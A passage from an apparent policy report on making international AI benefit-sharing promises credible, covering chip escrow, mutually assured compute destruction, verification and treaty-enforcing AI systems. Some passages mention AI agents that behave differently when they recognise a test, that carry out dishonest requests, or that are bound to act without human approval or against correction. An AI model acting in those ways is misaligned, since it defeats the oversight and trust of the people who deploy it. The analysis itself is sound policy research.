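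The allies could still matter if they had something of their own to lose. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the United States relies on them for capabilities that no amount of domestic investment could quickly replicate. ASML's customers need its engineers and spare parts to keep their machines running. If the Dutch government had been promised its own share of the gains from AI, it might see a broken promise to China as a warning and withhold service until the leader paid everyone. Farrell and Newman think American allies would be the most likely to build alternatives to American-controlled networks if they felt Washington was abusing them. A joint guarantee to the holders of several chokepoints would be much harder to break than a promise to China alone, provided the leader couldn't buy the others off one at a time.

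### How much a chokepoint could collect

Until the leader can replace the supplies, it is better off paying as long as each year's payment is less than it would lose from a year without them. After that, the threat to withhold supplies gives it no reason to pay. Suppose the leader owes the same amount every year for ever, and each payment counts 95 per cent as much as the one before. If replacing the supplies takes ten years, the threat covers the first ten payments, which make up 40 per cent of the promise's total value. If AI cuts the replacement time to three years, the threat covers only 14 per cent.

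A percentage of rapidly growing gains is harder to protect, because the payments are smallest while the chokepoint lasts. If the payment doubled each year for ten years and then levelled off, the first ten payments would make up about 5 per cent of the promise's value, and the first three about 0.05 per cent. The laggard would do better to ask for large fixed payments early, when cutting off supplies would hurt the leader most.

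Large payments also give the leader more reason to build a substitute. If China demanded $100 billion a year, the United States and its allies could build a complete magnet industry for less than one year's payment, and would start at once. Payments of $1 billion a year might last much longer, because replacing the supplier would hardly be worth the trouble. After the transition, the laggard could collect at most what the leader saves by not making the goods itself, which would be tiny compared with a real share of the gains.

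The leader could promise not to build a substitute, but governments are reluctant to leave their economies vulnerable to a rival. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this objection to a plan that would let the United States and China destroy each other's data centres. A state could use that power in an unrelated dispute. Similarly, China might cut off magnets over Taiwan as readily as over a missed payment.

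Even without such a promise, the laggard would usually have some warning. Refineries and magnet plants take years to build and are hard to hide, so China could see its leverage shrinking and restart its AI programme while cutting off supplies would still hurt the leader. If the leader's AI systems secretly designed a magnet that needed no rare earths, China would have much less warning.

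## Keeping the gap small and placing assets in hostage

Leverage such as China's control over magnet supplies weakens as the leader's technology improves, but two rivals could agree to try to preserve the laggard's leverage. They could limit how far the leader pulls ahead, or the leader could keep valuable assets where the laggard or a third party can seize or destroy them. If either approach worked, the leader could never renege without losing something.

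### Paying in know-how

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader compensates the laggard with technology. In each period, two states choose whether to fund AI research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery at the frontier could bring *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. In every later period, the state that reached it first gains and the other loses. Before transformative AI arrives, a piece of knowledge is worth twice as much to a state when only that state has it as when both do.

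Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard starts its own research, both race from then on. The leader gains because it is sure to be first and because fewer experiments mean fewer accidents. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research.

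Paying in cash would let the gap widen. Suppose the leader promises 1 a year for ever, which is worth 20 if each year counts 95 per cent as much as the one before, and racing is worth 5 to the laggard today. If the laggard will be too far behind to race after four years, the leader can stop paying then, and the laggard will have collected only 3.7. In Stafford and Trager's analysis, such a deal fails from the start. The laggard would start racing shortly before its threat expired, the leader, anticipating this, would stop paying earlier, and so on back to the first payment. With a single large payment, the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

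If the leader shares technology, the gap is the same after twenty years as at the start, so the leader keeps the same reason to share. Sharing cash can still work if discoveries come slowly, because the gap then takes a long time to widen. Sharing technology works better when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far away. Discoveries in AI now come quickly, but transformative AI may not be far away. If the next few discoveries could end the race, the laggard has little time to benefit from what it receives.

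### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

In one of Stafford and Trager's worked examples, research brings a discovery 40 per cent of the time, and one frontier discovery in ten brings transformative AI. The winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. The table adds the laggard's chance of winning if both sides raced to the end, calculated from those probabilities.

| How far behind the laggard is | Its chance of winning a race | Would the laggard keep the pact? | Would the leader keep it? |
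|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | 35% | No | Yes |
| Two discoveries | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Three discoveries | 17% | Yes | No |

A laggard one step behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader three steps ahead is safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning would keep doing research. If they are worth less, a distant laggard may drop out without getting anything in return, or the leader may share simply to prevent the accidents that a second research programme would cause.

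Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. When the loser loses only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has less to fear from a race, so at every distance it would refuse the pact and the laggard would accept it.

The pact can sometimes work without good monitoring. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over one piece of knowledge at a time on a fixed schedule. But a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

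Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts only barred other countries from getting the bomb. Countries without the bomb objected, and the final text promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though alliances explain part of this. Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a bargain, since Washington wasn't committed to giving such help when it signed and also helped some countries outside the treaty. Some studies find that civilian assistance made recipients more likely to seek weapons.

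The nuclear powers also promised to give up their own weapons eventually, without setting a date, and they still have them. States have therefore done better at sharing technology, which they could deliver year by year, than at keeping the distant promise to disarm. A guarantee of future shares resembles the distant promise.

The model has a similar limit. The leader doesn't share its last discovery, and neither side can act once transformative AI arrives. In the worked example, it arrives after 25 periods on average, and the laggard then loses 4 in every later period. The pact gives the laggard a share of the gains before that point, in a form that keeps it in the race, but it can't enforce a share of the gains afterwards.

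In practice, the laggard would also need more than know-how to keep its threat credible. The two states in the model differ only in knowledge, but China makes a small fraction of the AI chips that the United States does. If the United States shared every algorithm older than a certain date, roughly the rule Stafford and Trager suggest, the difference in chips could still widen the gap. China would also have to maintain a capable research workforce while doing no frontier research.

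### Growing side by side

Forethought considers an agreement that would continue after powerful AI arrives. Both sides would grow while keeping roughly the balance they started with, and each would retaliate against small breaches as they happened. A party that broke the agreement would gain a little and then lose the benefits of future cooperation.

This works only if each side can see the other's resources and military capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both sides care enough about the future. The second condition may require the two sides to stay vulnerable on purpose. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles so that neither could safely attack first. The leader and the laggard in AI could likewise each keep a way to disable the other's AI capabilities.

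Forethought's main worry is that one side could secretly build up the decisive technology. A breach stays small only if the other side detects it much faster than the technology grows. Suppose a party cheats by growing 10 per cent a month faster than agreed. If its rival notices after three months, the cheater is a third larger than it should be, and a modest response may be enough. If the rival takes a year, the cheater is three times as large as it should be.

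The parties could also agree on less at a time. Forethought suggests a first deal covering only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest later. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. That provision arguably made the treaty possible.

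Renegotiation hurts whichever side has become weaker. If the odds in Forethought's race for 10,000 units had shifted from 50–50 to 95–5 by the time of renewal, the leader would refuse anything less than about 6,300 units, while the laggard would accept as few as two. Both sides would know this in advance, so they might race for a strong position as the expiry date approached, and the first deal could collapse. Short deals limit how much either side can lose by trusting the other, as in the rare-earth truce, but they leave the laggard's long-term share undecided.

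### Limits built into chips

Hardware could make it harder to break an agreed balance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving each AI chip a small guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove what the chip had done and stop it from breaking agreed rules. One use the paper discusses is preserving a balance of power, so that no country can easily push its AI far beyond its rivals'. For example, the processors on both sides might block any training run above a certain size until both governments raised the limit.

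A leader that wanted to break away would then first have to defeat the devices on a large scale. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking rules on AI development would require compromising many chips, while breaking rules on how people use a finished model might take only a few, and stealing a model might take only one. The devices are therefore better suited to enforcing a limit on the leader's growth than a promise about what it will do with a model it already has.

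The two sides would have to trust the devices, and Aarne and Petrie suggest designs that need little trust. Each bloc could build the enclosures that protect and govern the other's chips, which would give each a reason to make them hard to open. Or each device could contain two processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs disagreed.

The limits would miss some routes to a lead. Existing chips lack the devices, so the parties would have to account for large stocks of these chips, and a government could secretly make more. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a leader could pull ahead without exceeding a limit on computing power. The biggest difficulty is that the leader has to accept the limit while it is ahead. Washington would be giving up some relative power and could reasonably ask for more in return than the laggard's restraint.

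### Chips held abroad

Under an escrow arrangement, the leader can still pull ahead, but it loses something valuable if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest found three difficulties with using escrow to back such promises.

One difficulty is deciding when to return the assets. If the leader gets them back on a fixed date, it can break its promise the next day. A guarantee that runs for decades makes this worse, because no return date would be late enough. Patell and Guest suggest choosing an asset that can stay in escrow permanently while its owner goes on using it. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the holder could return the assets a set number of years after the leader reached some AI milestone, which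 would give the laggard time to catch up or negotiate.

The second difficulty is the size of the deposit, because today's sums may look trivial later. Patell and Guest speculate that the leader could deposit things AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, or add to the deposit as its economy grows.

Chips could solve part of this problem because their value grows with the AI economy. Suppose the leader's income is proportional to its computing power, it keeps half of its chips abroad, and it owes the laggard a percentage of its income every year. If it reneges, it stops paying permanently but loses the chips abroad until it can replace them. If the leader discounts future income by 5 per cent a year, the threat of this loss would deter it from reneging on payments of up to about 5 per cent of income if replacement took two years, and about 11 per cent if it took five.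 These percentages don't fall as the leader gets richer, so escrowed chips could back a share of a growing total, which reputation and a fixed penalty can't do.

The leader could still weaken the arrangement by building its new data centres at home, which would shrink the share held abroad without any open breach. It could also keep copies of its models' weights, so it would still have the models if it lost the chips.

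Finally, a leader with powerful AI might take the assets back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw the leader attack a rival, so the leader would have to strike both at once. This protects against an attack better than against non-payment. The host would also have to be willing to act. A country that relied on the leader for its defence might not be, and one willing to seize the chips might prefer to keep them rather than destroy them.

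### Mutually assured compute destruction

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Each side can destroy the other's data centres. All AI research becomes public, which lets companies in many countries catch up. The scenario's six authors recommend the plan but don't predict that governments will adopt it. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep an advantage in compute.

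The reason for the destruction is that computing power keeps growing under the deal. If superintelligence was a year away in 2029, Kokotajlo said, the extra chips might put it a month away by 2033. If the deal then collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than the one it had prevented. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates the effect using the group's own figures. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

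Both governments would first need to know where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes joint control over the supply of new chips and a move of all chips into data centres that both sides audit. Kokotajlo then gave two ways to make the new data centres vulnerable, and recommended using both:

- American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need a code from the United States.
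- The United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country within American reach, such as Canada. If one side moved to seize the other's, the staff would presumably destroy the chips before losing them.

The second method is cruder but harder to hack. It also keeps the fighting away from home territory, where firing missiles at data centres near Washington could start a world war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), also threatens a rival's AI projects, but it relies on each state's own means of sabotage. Under Plan A, both governments would deliberately make their own data centres vulnerable.

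If one side started an intelligence explosion, stopped letting others see its research or went to war, the other could destroy that side's data centres and would expect to lose its own in return. Both would keep chips in storage equal to what they had before the deal, so any new race would start from roughly the 2029 level. Kokotajlo thinks the deal would get stronger each year, because returning to that level would harm each economy more as it came to rely on AI. That would also solve a problem with escrow deposits, which matter less to the leader as it grows richer.

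### The objections and the replies

Much of the criticism concerns whether anyone would use the power to destroy. Forethought argues that the threat of retaliation, which stops both sides from firing nuclear weapons, would here stop the victim of a breach from punishing it, because China would lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's. It adds that the chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or the cheater could quickly rebuild, so punishment would cost both countries most of their physical economies. Nor would it help China win the race. In the 2040 scenario China has a little over half as much compute as the United States, but its stored chips are only a tenth of the American stock. The cheater might also copy its models out before its chips were destroyed.

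Kokotajlo accepted that a government might back down. He argued that if a breach isn't frightening enough to justify the loss, the danger is probably tolerable, and the world would still have gained several years of slower progress and better information. His reply is reasonable if governments judge the danger well, but Forethought's point about speed weakens it, because a government that deliberates for a few days could find that the explosion is already over.

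Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that placing valuable data centres within a rival's reach also creates pressure to strike first, because a government that expects to lose them may act early or react to a false alarm. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack don't create this pressure. Its strength would depend on whether a first strike could prevent retaliation. If the codes worked, it couldn't, since the victim would only have to stop sending them. But if one side had secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its own chips, or had troops ready to defend its data centres, it might hope to destroy the other's compute and keep its own. Forethought would therefore ban each country's forces from going near its own data centres.

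*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode set in 2031, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new training method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. The essay argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would resolve such disagreements, and that any procedure acceptable to one would probably be unacceptable to the other. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought public research plus mutual vulnerability was still better than the present situation.

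In the discussion that followed, the essay's author added that the two economies might not depend equally on AI. If China relied on AI chips less than the United States did, it could gain by triggering the destruction, and Washington would refuse the deal for that reason. But the stored chips give China a reason not to trigger it, since it would fall further behind in compute. China's incentive would therefore depend on whether Beijing cared more about the two economies or about the AI race, and neither government could be sure which mattered more to the other.

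The same author pointed out that radar can detect a missile launch, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree. Kokotajlo said bad judgement by regulators was the group's greatest concern. He proposes publishing data-centre activity as it happens, so that scientists, other governments and rival companies can raise the alarm. He thinks any plan for building superintelligence carries this risk, and that people who find it unacceptable should favour a full shutdown.

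More countries would make the arrangement harder to balance. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within American reach and some within Chinese reach, so that neither power alone could stop Europe. The hosts would also want something in return. Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that a host might welcome money, influence or part-ownership. Friedman also reports that the group itself estimates a 3 to 15 per cent chance that the plan happens and, if it does, about a 48 per cent chance that it collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years.

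The larger problem for a guarantee is that Kokotajlo wants destruction to have such serious consequences that nobody would resort to it over a tariff. A late or reduced payment is a dispute of similar size, so the threat could help stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage but wouldn't be a credible way to enforce payment. Codes might allow smaller penalties, such as switching off 2 per cent of the leader's chips for a missed payment, but the leader could switch off the same number of the laggard's chips, which would hurt the laggard more in proportion.

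Forethought would rather avoid the dangerous build-up by stopping the construction of data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly. It argues that governments could add chips later but would be reluctant to destroy them. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative, though he prefers growth in chips because a government can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. If governments let compute grow, Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. Neither side could then back out of its threat, but both would have to trust the systems to recognise a real violation.

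## Verification and AI systems that enforce agreements

A laggard has to notice a broken promise before it can punish the breach, and noticing may not be enough. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 despite its commitments in the Budapest Memorandum, and the breach was widely known. Inspectors, cameras and tamper-resistant chips could help a laggard find out whether the leader is keeping its word. Enforcing the promise is a separate task, and several writers propose giving it to AI systems.

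### Counting the chips

A laggard waiting for its share would want to know how much compute the leader has, whether the leader runs undisclosed projects, how much it gains from AI, and whether it has divided those gains as agreed. Research on verification deals mostly with compute and hidden projects.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with such agreements. Inspectors could start immediately with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and hidden sites may be hard to find.

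Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could re-run samples in a facility that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of the guarantee processors Aarne and Petrie want to add to AI chips would take less than two years to design and test. Patell and Guest (2026) cite an estimate of several years for the technology as a whole. Scher and Thiergart judged that most verification methods needed years of research, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without these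 methods.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on that kind of access. It proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. Governments would look for missing chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

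Scher and colleagues believe this would work if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also accept that it would give up the American lead and that inspections could expose sensitive information.

Unlike their treaty, which stops both countries, a guarantee stops only the laggard, so inspectors in the leader's data centres would be monitoring a programme that was allowed to grow. The leader would have more to hide from them, since its newest work would be the most valuable thing a rival could steal. It might let them count its chips but not see what the chips were computing.

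Using several *verification layers* could make up for some of the weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a layer as a set of similar methods that together cover everything inspectors need to check, so a second layer can catch what the first one misses. If three independent layers each missed one breach in five, only one breach in 125 would escape all three. But the layers wouldn't be independent if they all relied on the same incomplete list of chips.

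In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that perfect verification is impossible and that governments should aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying makes sense. She adds that independent evaluators inside AI companies, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, wouldn't settle doubts between rival states.

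### Measuring the gains

These proposals provide little guidance on the size and division of the gains. Scher and Thiergart leave benefit-sharing out of their review, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted limits training and research but does not divide profits.

By Wagman's standard, the leader must expect to lose more by hiding its gains than it saves. Suppose it owes 10 per cent of gains worth 1,000 but reports only 700, which saves it 30. If auditors have a 40 per cent chance of finding out, the penalty must be more than 75. A lower chance of detection would require a larger penalty, and detection would be difficult. A company that uses AI only to run its own factories has no AI sales for auditors to check, and a government wouldn't put a price on what AI does for its armed forces. The two sides could also disagree in good faith about how much of a country's growth came from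 AI.

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) point out that a state expecting regular transfers would soon notice if they stopped, while a breach inside another government's networks could take much longer to discover. A fixed payment therefore needs almost no verification, but a percentage can be checked only if both sides know the total.

The parties could avoid part of this problem by sharing something that inspectors can count. If the laggard had a right to 10 per cent of the running time of the leader's chips, it would need a list of chips to verify its share, rather than an account of the leader's whole economy. Its computing time would also grow as the leader built more data centres. But the leader could still cut off access, or reduce the value of each hour by keeping its best models off the laggard's portion.

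AI might eventually do the auditing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a system both sides trusted could examine sensitive material and reveal only the answer to an agreed question. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an AI system can also be more trustworthy if it is credibly committed to erasing private information afterwards. Such an auditor could read the leader's tax and company records and report a single figure. Both governments would have to trust it, and it could audit only the records the leader gave it.

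### Proposals for enforcement

A laggard that knows the leader has cheated still needs a way to act on that knowledge. The table lists the main proposals for providing one through technology. Most were designed for other purposes, such as preventing a first strike, so the last column covers how each would deal with a leader that simply stopped paying.

| Proposal | What happens on a breach | Effect on a missed payment |
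|---|---|---|
| AI agents that follow a treaty | The agents refuse to carry out the forbidden act | Useful only if the agents handle the payments |
| Foreclosure guarantees, which remove the leader's ability to dominate | The leader has no system able or willing to help it | None directly, though the laggard may keep other leverage |
| Weapons that can only defend | The weapons don't fire | None |
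| Automatic penalties | Some of the leader's assets lock or stop working | Could lock a few assets until the leader pays |
| AI systems that carry out the deal against their owner's later wishes | The leader's own systems impose a loss on it | Could impose a loss larger than the payment |
| An enforcer built by both sides | A force outside the leader's control steps in | Could seize what the leader owes while it is strong enough |

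### AI that refuses to break a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that states deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Given an instruction, the agent would find the parts of the treaty that might apply and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration panel. It would then estimate how likely the action was to break the treaty, and refuse if the risk was higher than the parties had agreed to accept.

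They think AI agents that refuse to break a treaty could make a promise to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable. But these agents can only block things that someone asks them to do, so a government that wanted to stop paying could give the job to human officials or other software. The promise would be safer if the agents ran the tax system and the treasury and refused to process any budget that left out the laggard's share. The leader would then have to replace much of its administration to avoid paying, which would become harder as AI did more of the government's work.

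A government's promise to share could become less believable than it is today if AI agents that aren't bound to keep agreements took over officials' work. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, people cheated more when they could delegate a task to AI, and AI agents carried out dishonest requests far more often than human agents did. Unbound AI agents would also be less likely than officials to leak evidence of a breach.

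The agents would need to interpret law reliably. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, and judges gave them average to superior scores. The arguments were well organised but weaker on legal analysis. When Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models how to identify customary international law, the models described the correct method but had not used it to reach their own answers. An agent's explanation may therefore not show why it accepted or refused an order. Training can also lead an agent to interpret law in its owner's favour.

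Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the parties could test the agents until both were satisfied with their decisions, much as people assess human judges by their record without reading their minds. This is reasonable for ordinary disputes, but less reassuring if an agent can recognise a test and behave differently outside it, as some AI systems have done. In December 2025 they thought agents were still too unreliable to use immediately. Better legal reasoning would fix some of these faults, but wouldn't by itself let a foreign government confirm which agents the leader was using or whether the next version would also follow the treaty.

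Patell and Guest suggest something similar for their narrower promise of restraint. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into a *model specification*, the document that sets out how a system should behave, drawing on pledges the United States has already made in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué. Even if American officials could easily remove the rule, rivals would learn a little about American intentions from its inclusion. They would learn more if the government had to announce changes, audit any version without the rule and limit who could use it. A rule about sovereignty would protect a laggard from conquest but wouldn't entitle it to any money.

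### Removing the ability to dominate

A *foreclosure guarantee*, in Patell and Guest's term, is a step the leader takes now that makes it very hard or impossible for it to threaten its rivals' survival later. The leader could build AI systems that lack the abilities such a threat would require, such as designing powerful new weapons, or systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even on their operator's orders. If a laggard were sure of either, it wouldn't need to know the leader's intentions.

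Patell and Guest find several problems with this. Dangerous abilities may appear as systems' general abilities improve, so developers would have to keep removing them. Developers also can't yet make a system refuse reliably. The laggard would also have to confirm that every system it knew about was safe and that no others existed, which brings back the difficulty of finding hidden projects.

The leader could also gain an advantage through research. An AI system that was never used in weapons might still invent materials, sensors or rockets for the leader's armed forces. A guarantee that covered these inventions would also block a lot of civilian research, which would reduce the gains the parties meant to share.

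The leader could also use a safe system to build an unsafe successor. Patell and Guest consider having each system help build its successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee. This would have to work every time, and a 99 per cent success rate would still leave about an 18 per cent chance of a failure within twenty generations. Scher and Thiergart think that with a few years of research, developers could probably make current systems refuse to violate international agreements, but that doing so with much more capable systems might be extremely difficult.

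Even a perfect foreclosure guarantee wouldn't make the leader pay. It would, however, leave the leader open to whatever leverage the laggard kept.

### Weapons that can only defend

In 1987 Drexler described *active shields*, weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in attack. Patell and Guest consider whether AI could make such weapons practical by having the weapon assess whether its owner was under attack. A simpler version would limit where a weapon could go. For example, a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only have to detect its own position. The locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, though they restrain individuals rather than the state that owns the weapon.

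The laggard would have to believe that the limits worked, that the leader couldn't remove them, and that it wasn't building other weapons without them. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal. Both sides would have to be unable to fool the weapons about whether an attack had happened, but Patell and Guest warn that each would favour triggers it privately knew how to fool.

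Another weakness is that enough interceptors, though purely defensive, would remove the laggard's ability to retaliate. If the leader kept even a modest number of ordinary offensive weapons, adding interceptors could make it safer for the leader to strike first.

### Penalties that apply themselves

Patell and Guest also consider *automatic degradation*, a mechanism that would lock or damage some of the leader's own assets if there were evidence that it had struck first. In their simplest example, the mechanism would cut power to the leader's important military data centres. The parties would agree in advance how long the penalty would last and how quickly it would fade. The United Nations' procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran was somewhat similar because sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

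Breaches would be rare, so false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose the leader has a 1 per cent chance of launching a strike in any year, and the system detects 99 per cent of strikes but also raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the years without one. About two thirds of its alarms would be false. Over 30 years without a strike, the leader would have a 45 per cent chance of suffering a mistaken penalty at least once. Because such an error could be disastrous, the leader would demand a way to cancel mistaken penalties, but a dominant leader could misuse it to cancel a deserved one.

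Automatic penalties are better suited to missed payments than to attacks. Both sides can easily see whether a fixed transfer has arrived. The penalty can also be small, such as locking 1 per cent of the leader's chips until it pays, so a mistake would do little harm. If the leader owed a percentage instead of a fixed amount, the parties might dispute the sum, but the system could require the undisputed part at once and leave the rest to arbitration.

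The leader could still escape by building new chips and AI systems without the locks. Patell and Guest think the cost of doing so would deter it somewhat. They also mention that any attempt to build such systems could trigger the penalty, but this would again depend on finding hidden projects.

### Enforcers beyond the leader's control

The leader could also hand some of its decisions to an AI system that would carry out the agreement even if the leader changed its mind. Forethought suggests that each side could bind itself with a system that, if its owner broke the deal, would damage enough of the owner's assets to make the breach not worthwhile. The system could also retaliate after its owner had lost the will to and, unlike the Soviet Dead Hand, answer a small breach with a small response. This could keep the leader from cutting payments a little at a time, because the system wouldn't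 reconsider at each cut whether it was too small to fight over.

The laggard would have to know what the leader's system did. Forethought suggests mutual inspections but concedes that they might not establish this. Even if a system were very good at detecting breaches, its owner could have secretly told it to ignore them.

The ability to make credible commitments also makes threats credible. A leader with an AI system that would certainly carry out its orders could use it to guarantee payment to laggards, or punishment for any that complained. Patell and Guest raise the opposite worry, that rivals could press the United States into unreasonable promises once they knew it could bind itself.

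Forethought's other idea is for the United States and China to jointly build an impartial military force, strong enough to deter either country from breaking the deal and controlled by AI systems bound to the deal's terms. A world police force has never been practical, partly because any force strong enough to do the job would be extremely valuable to whoever captured it. Forethought thinks the danger of capture might matter much less with AI in control, because the two countries would jointly design the AI's motives and could in principle make them easy to verify and hard to tamper with.

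Treaty-following agents and foreclosure guarantees share several unsolved problems. Developers can't yet reliably give an AI system the motives they intend. The leader would probably supply most of the chips and expertise, so the laggard would have to check everything it supplied for hidden loyalties. If the AI enforcing the treaty misread it or had the wrong motives, both countries might be too weak to stop it.

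The enforcer would also have to keep up with the leader. If the two started out equal and the leader's military strength doubled every year while the enforcer's stayed the same, the enforcer would have only about 3 per cent of the leader's strength after five years. The agreement would therefore have to give it a fixed percentage of all new chips and weapons. The advantage over a promise to the laggard is that the enforcer could respond to the first missed delivery while it was still nearly as strong as the leader. But the leader, while still ahead, would have to help build a force capable of defeating it. Forethought is unsure whether its enforcement ideas would work, though it is more hopeful than not, and expects that officials might find them too strange or untested.

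### The cost of a promise nobody can change

A device that the leader can't switch off makes a promise easier to believe, but it also preserves any mistake in the promise. Governments would fix the terms before they knew what AI would produce or what they would want from it. Patell and Guest note that the ability to change an AI system's goals is widely thought necessary to prevent accidents, and that a guarantee passed down to every successor would deliberately suppress this ability. Citing a 2022 paper on AI and lock-in by Finnveden and colleagues, they warn that the same technology could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles.

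Forethought suggests a clause that would cancel a deal if a future AI model that the parties had agreed on judged the deal to have been bad. It also suggests limiting private individuals' early deals to perhaps 10 per cent of what each person will eventually own. A similar cap might work between states, but only if enforcement were reliable, because a state that had fallen behind and doubted it would receive its share would want more than the cap allowed.

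Maas and Olasunkanmi would let an arbitration panel update the meaning of a treaty, so that human judgement could correct the AI agents over time. If the panel's rulings moved too far from what the parties wanted, a state might withdraw from the treaty.

The right to withdraw is a particular problem for a guarantee. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom, and recommends letting them leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This may be sensible when all states are limiting the same activity, because each can resume if another leaves. Under a guarantee, the leader could wait until the laggard had fallen far behind and then give notice. The laggard couldn't rebuild its AI programme in four months.

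Requiring the laggard's consent to any change would stop the leader from rewriting the agreement on its own, but a dominant leader might be able to force the laggard to consent. The parties could allow small corrections, such as replacing a faulty sensor, while making the laggard's percentage very hard to change. They would still have to decide who could revise the definition of a gain from AI, which will need updating as the economy changes. If the leader could narrow that definition, it could pay much less without changing the percentage.

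## Ownership and votes now instead of payments later

A leader can narrow the definition of a gain only because the laggard is still waiting to be paid. The laggard could instead ask for something it would hold from the day it stopped racing, such as a signed claim on a company's profits, shares in the company, or joint control of the AI project. But these rights depend on law, and the leader's government can change its own laws. The value of each arrangement therefore depends on what the laggard would still have if the laws changed.

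### A contract to share extreme profits

The best-known claim on future AI income is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would pledge in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could have produced them. The rates work like income tax bands, rising as the company's profit grows relative to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year.

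O'Keefe and colleagues apply the rates to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate | Profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
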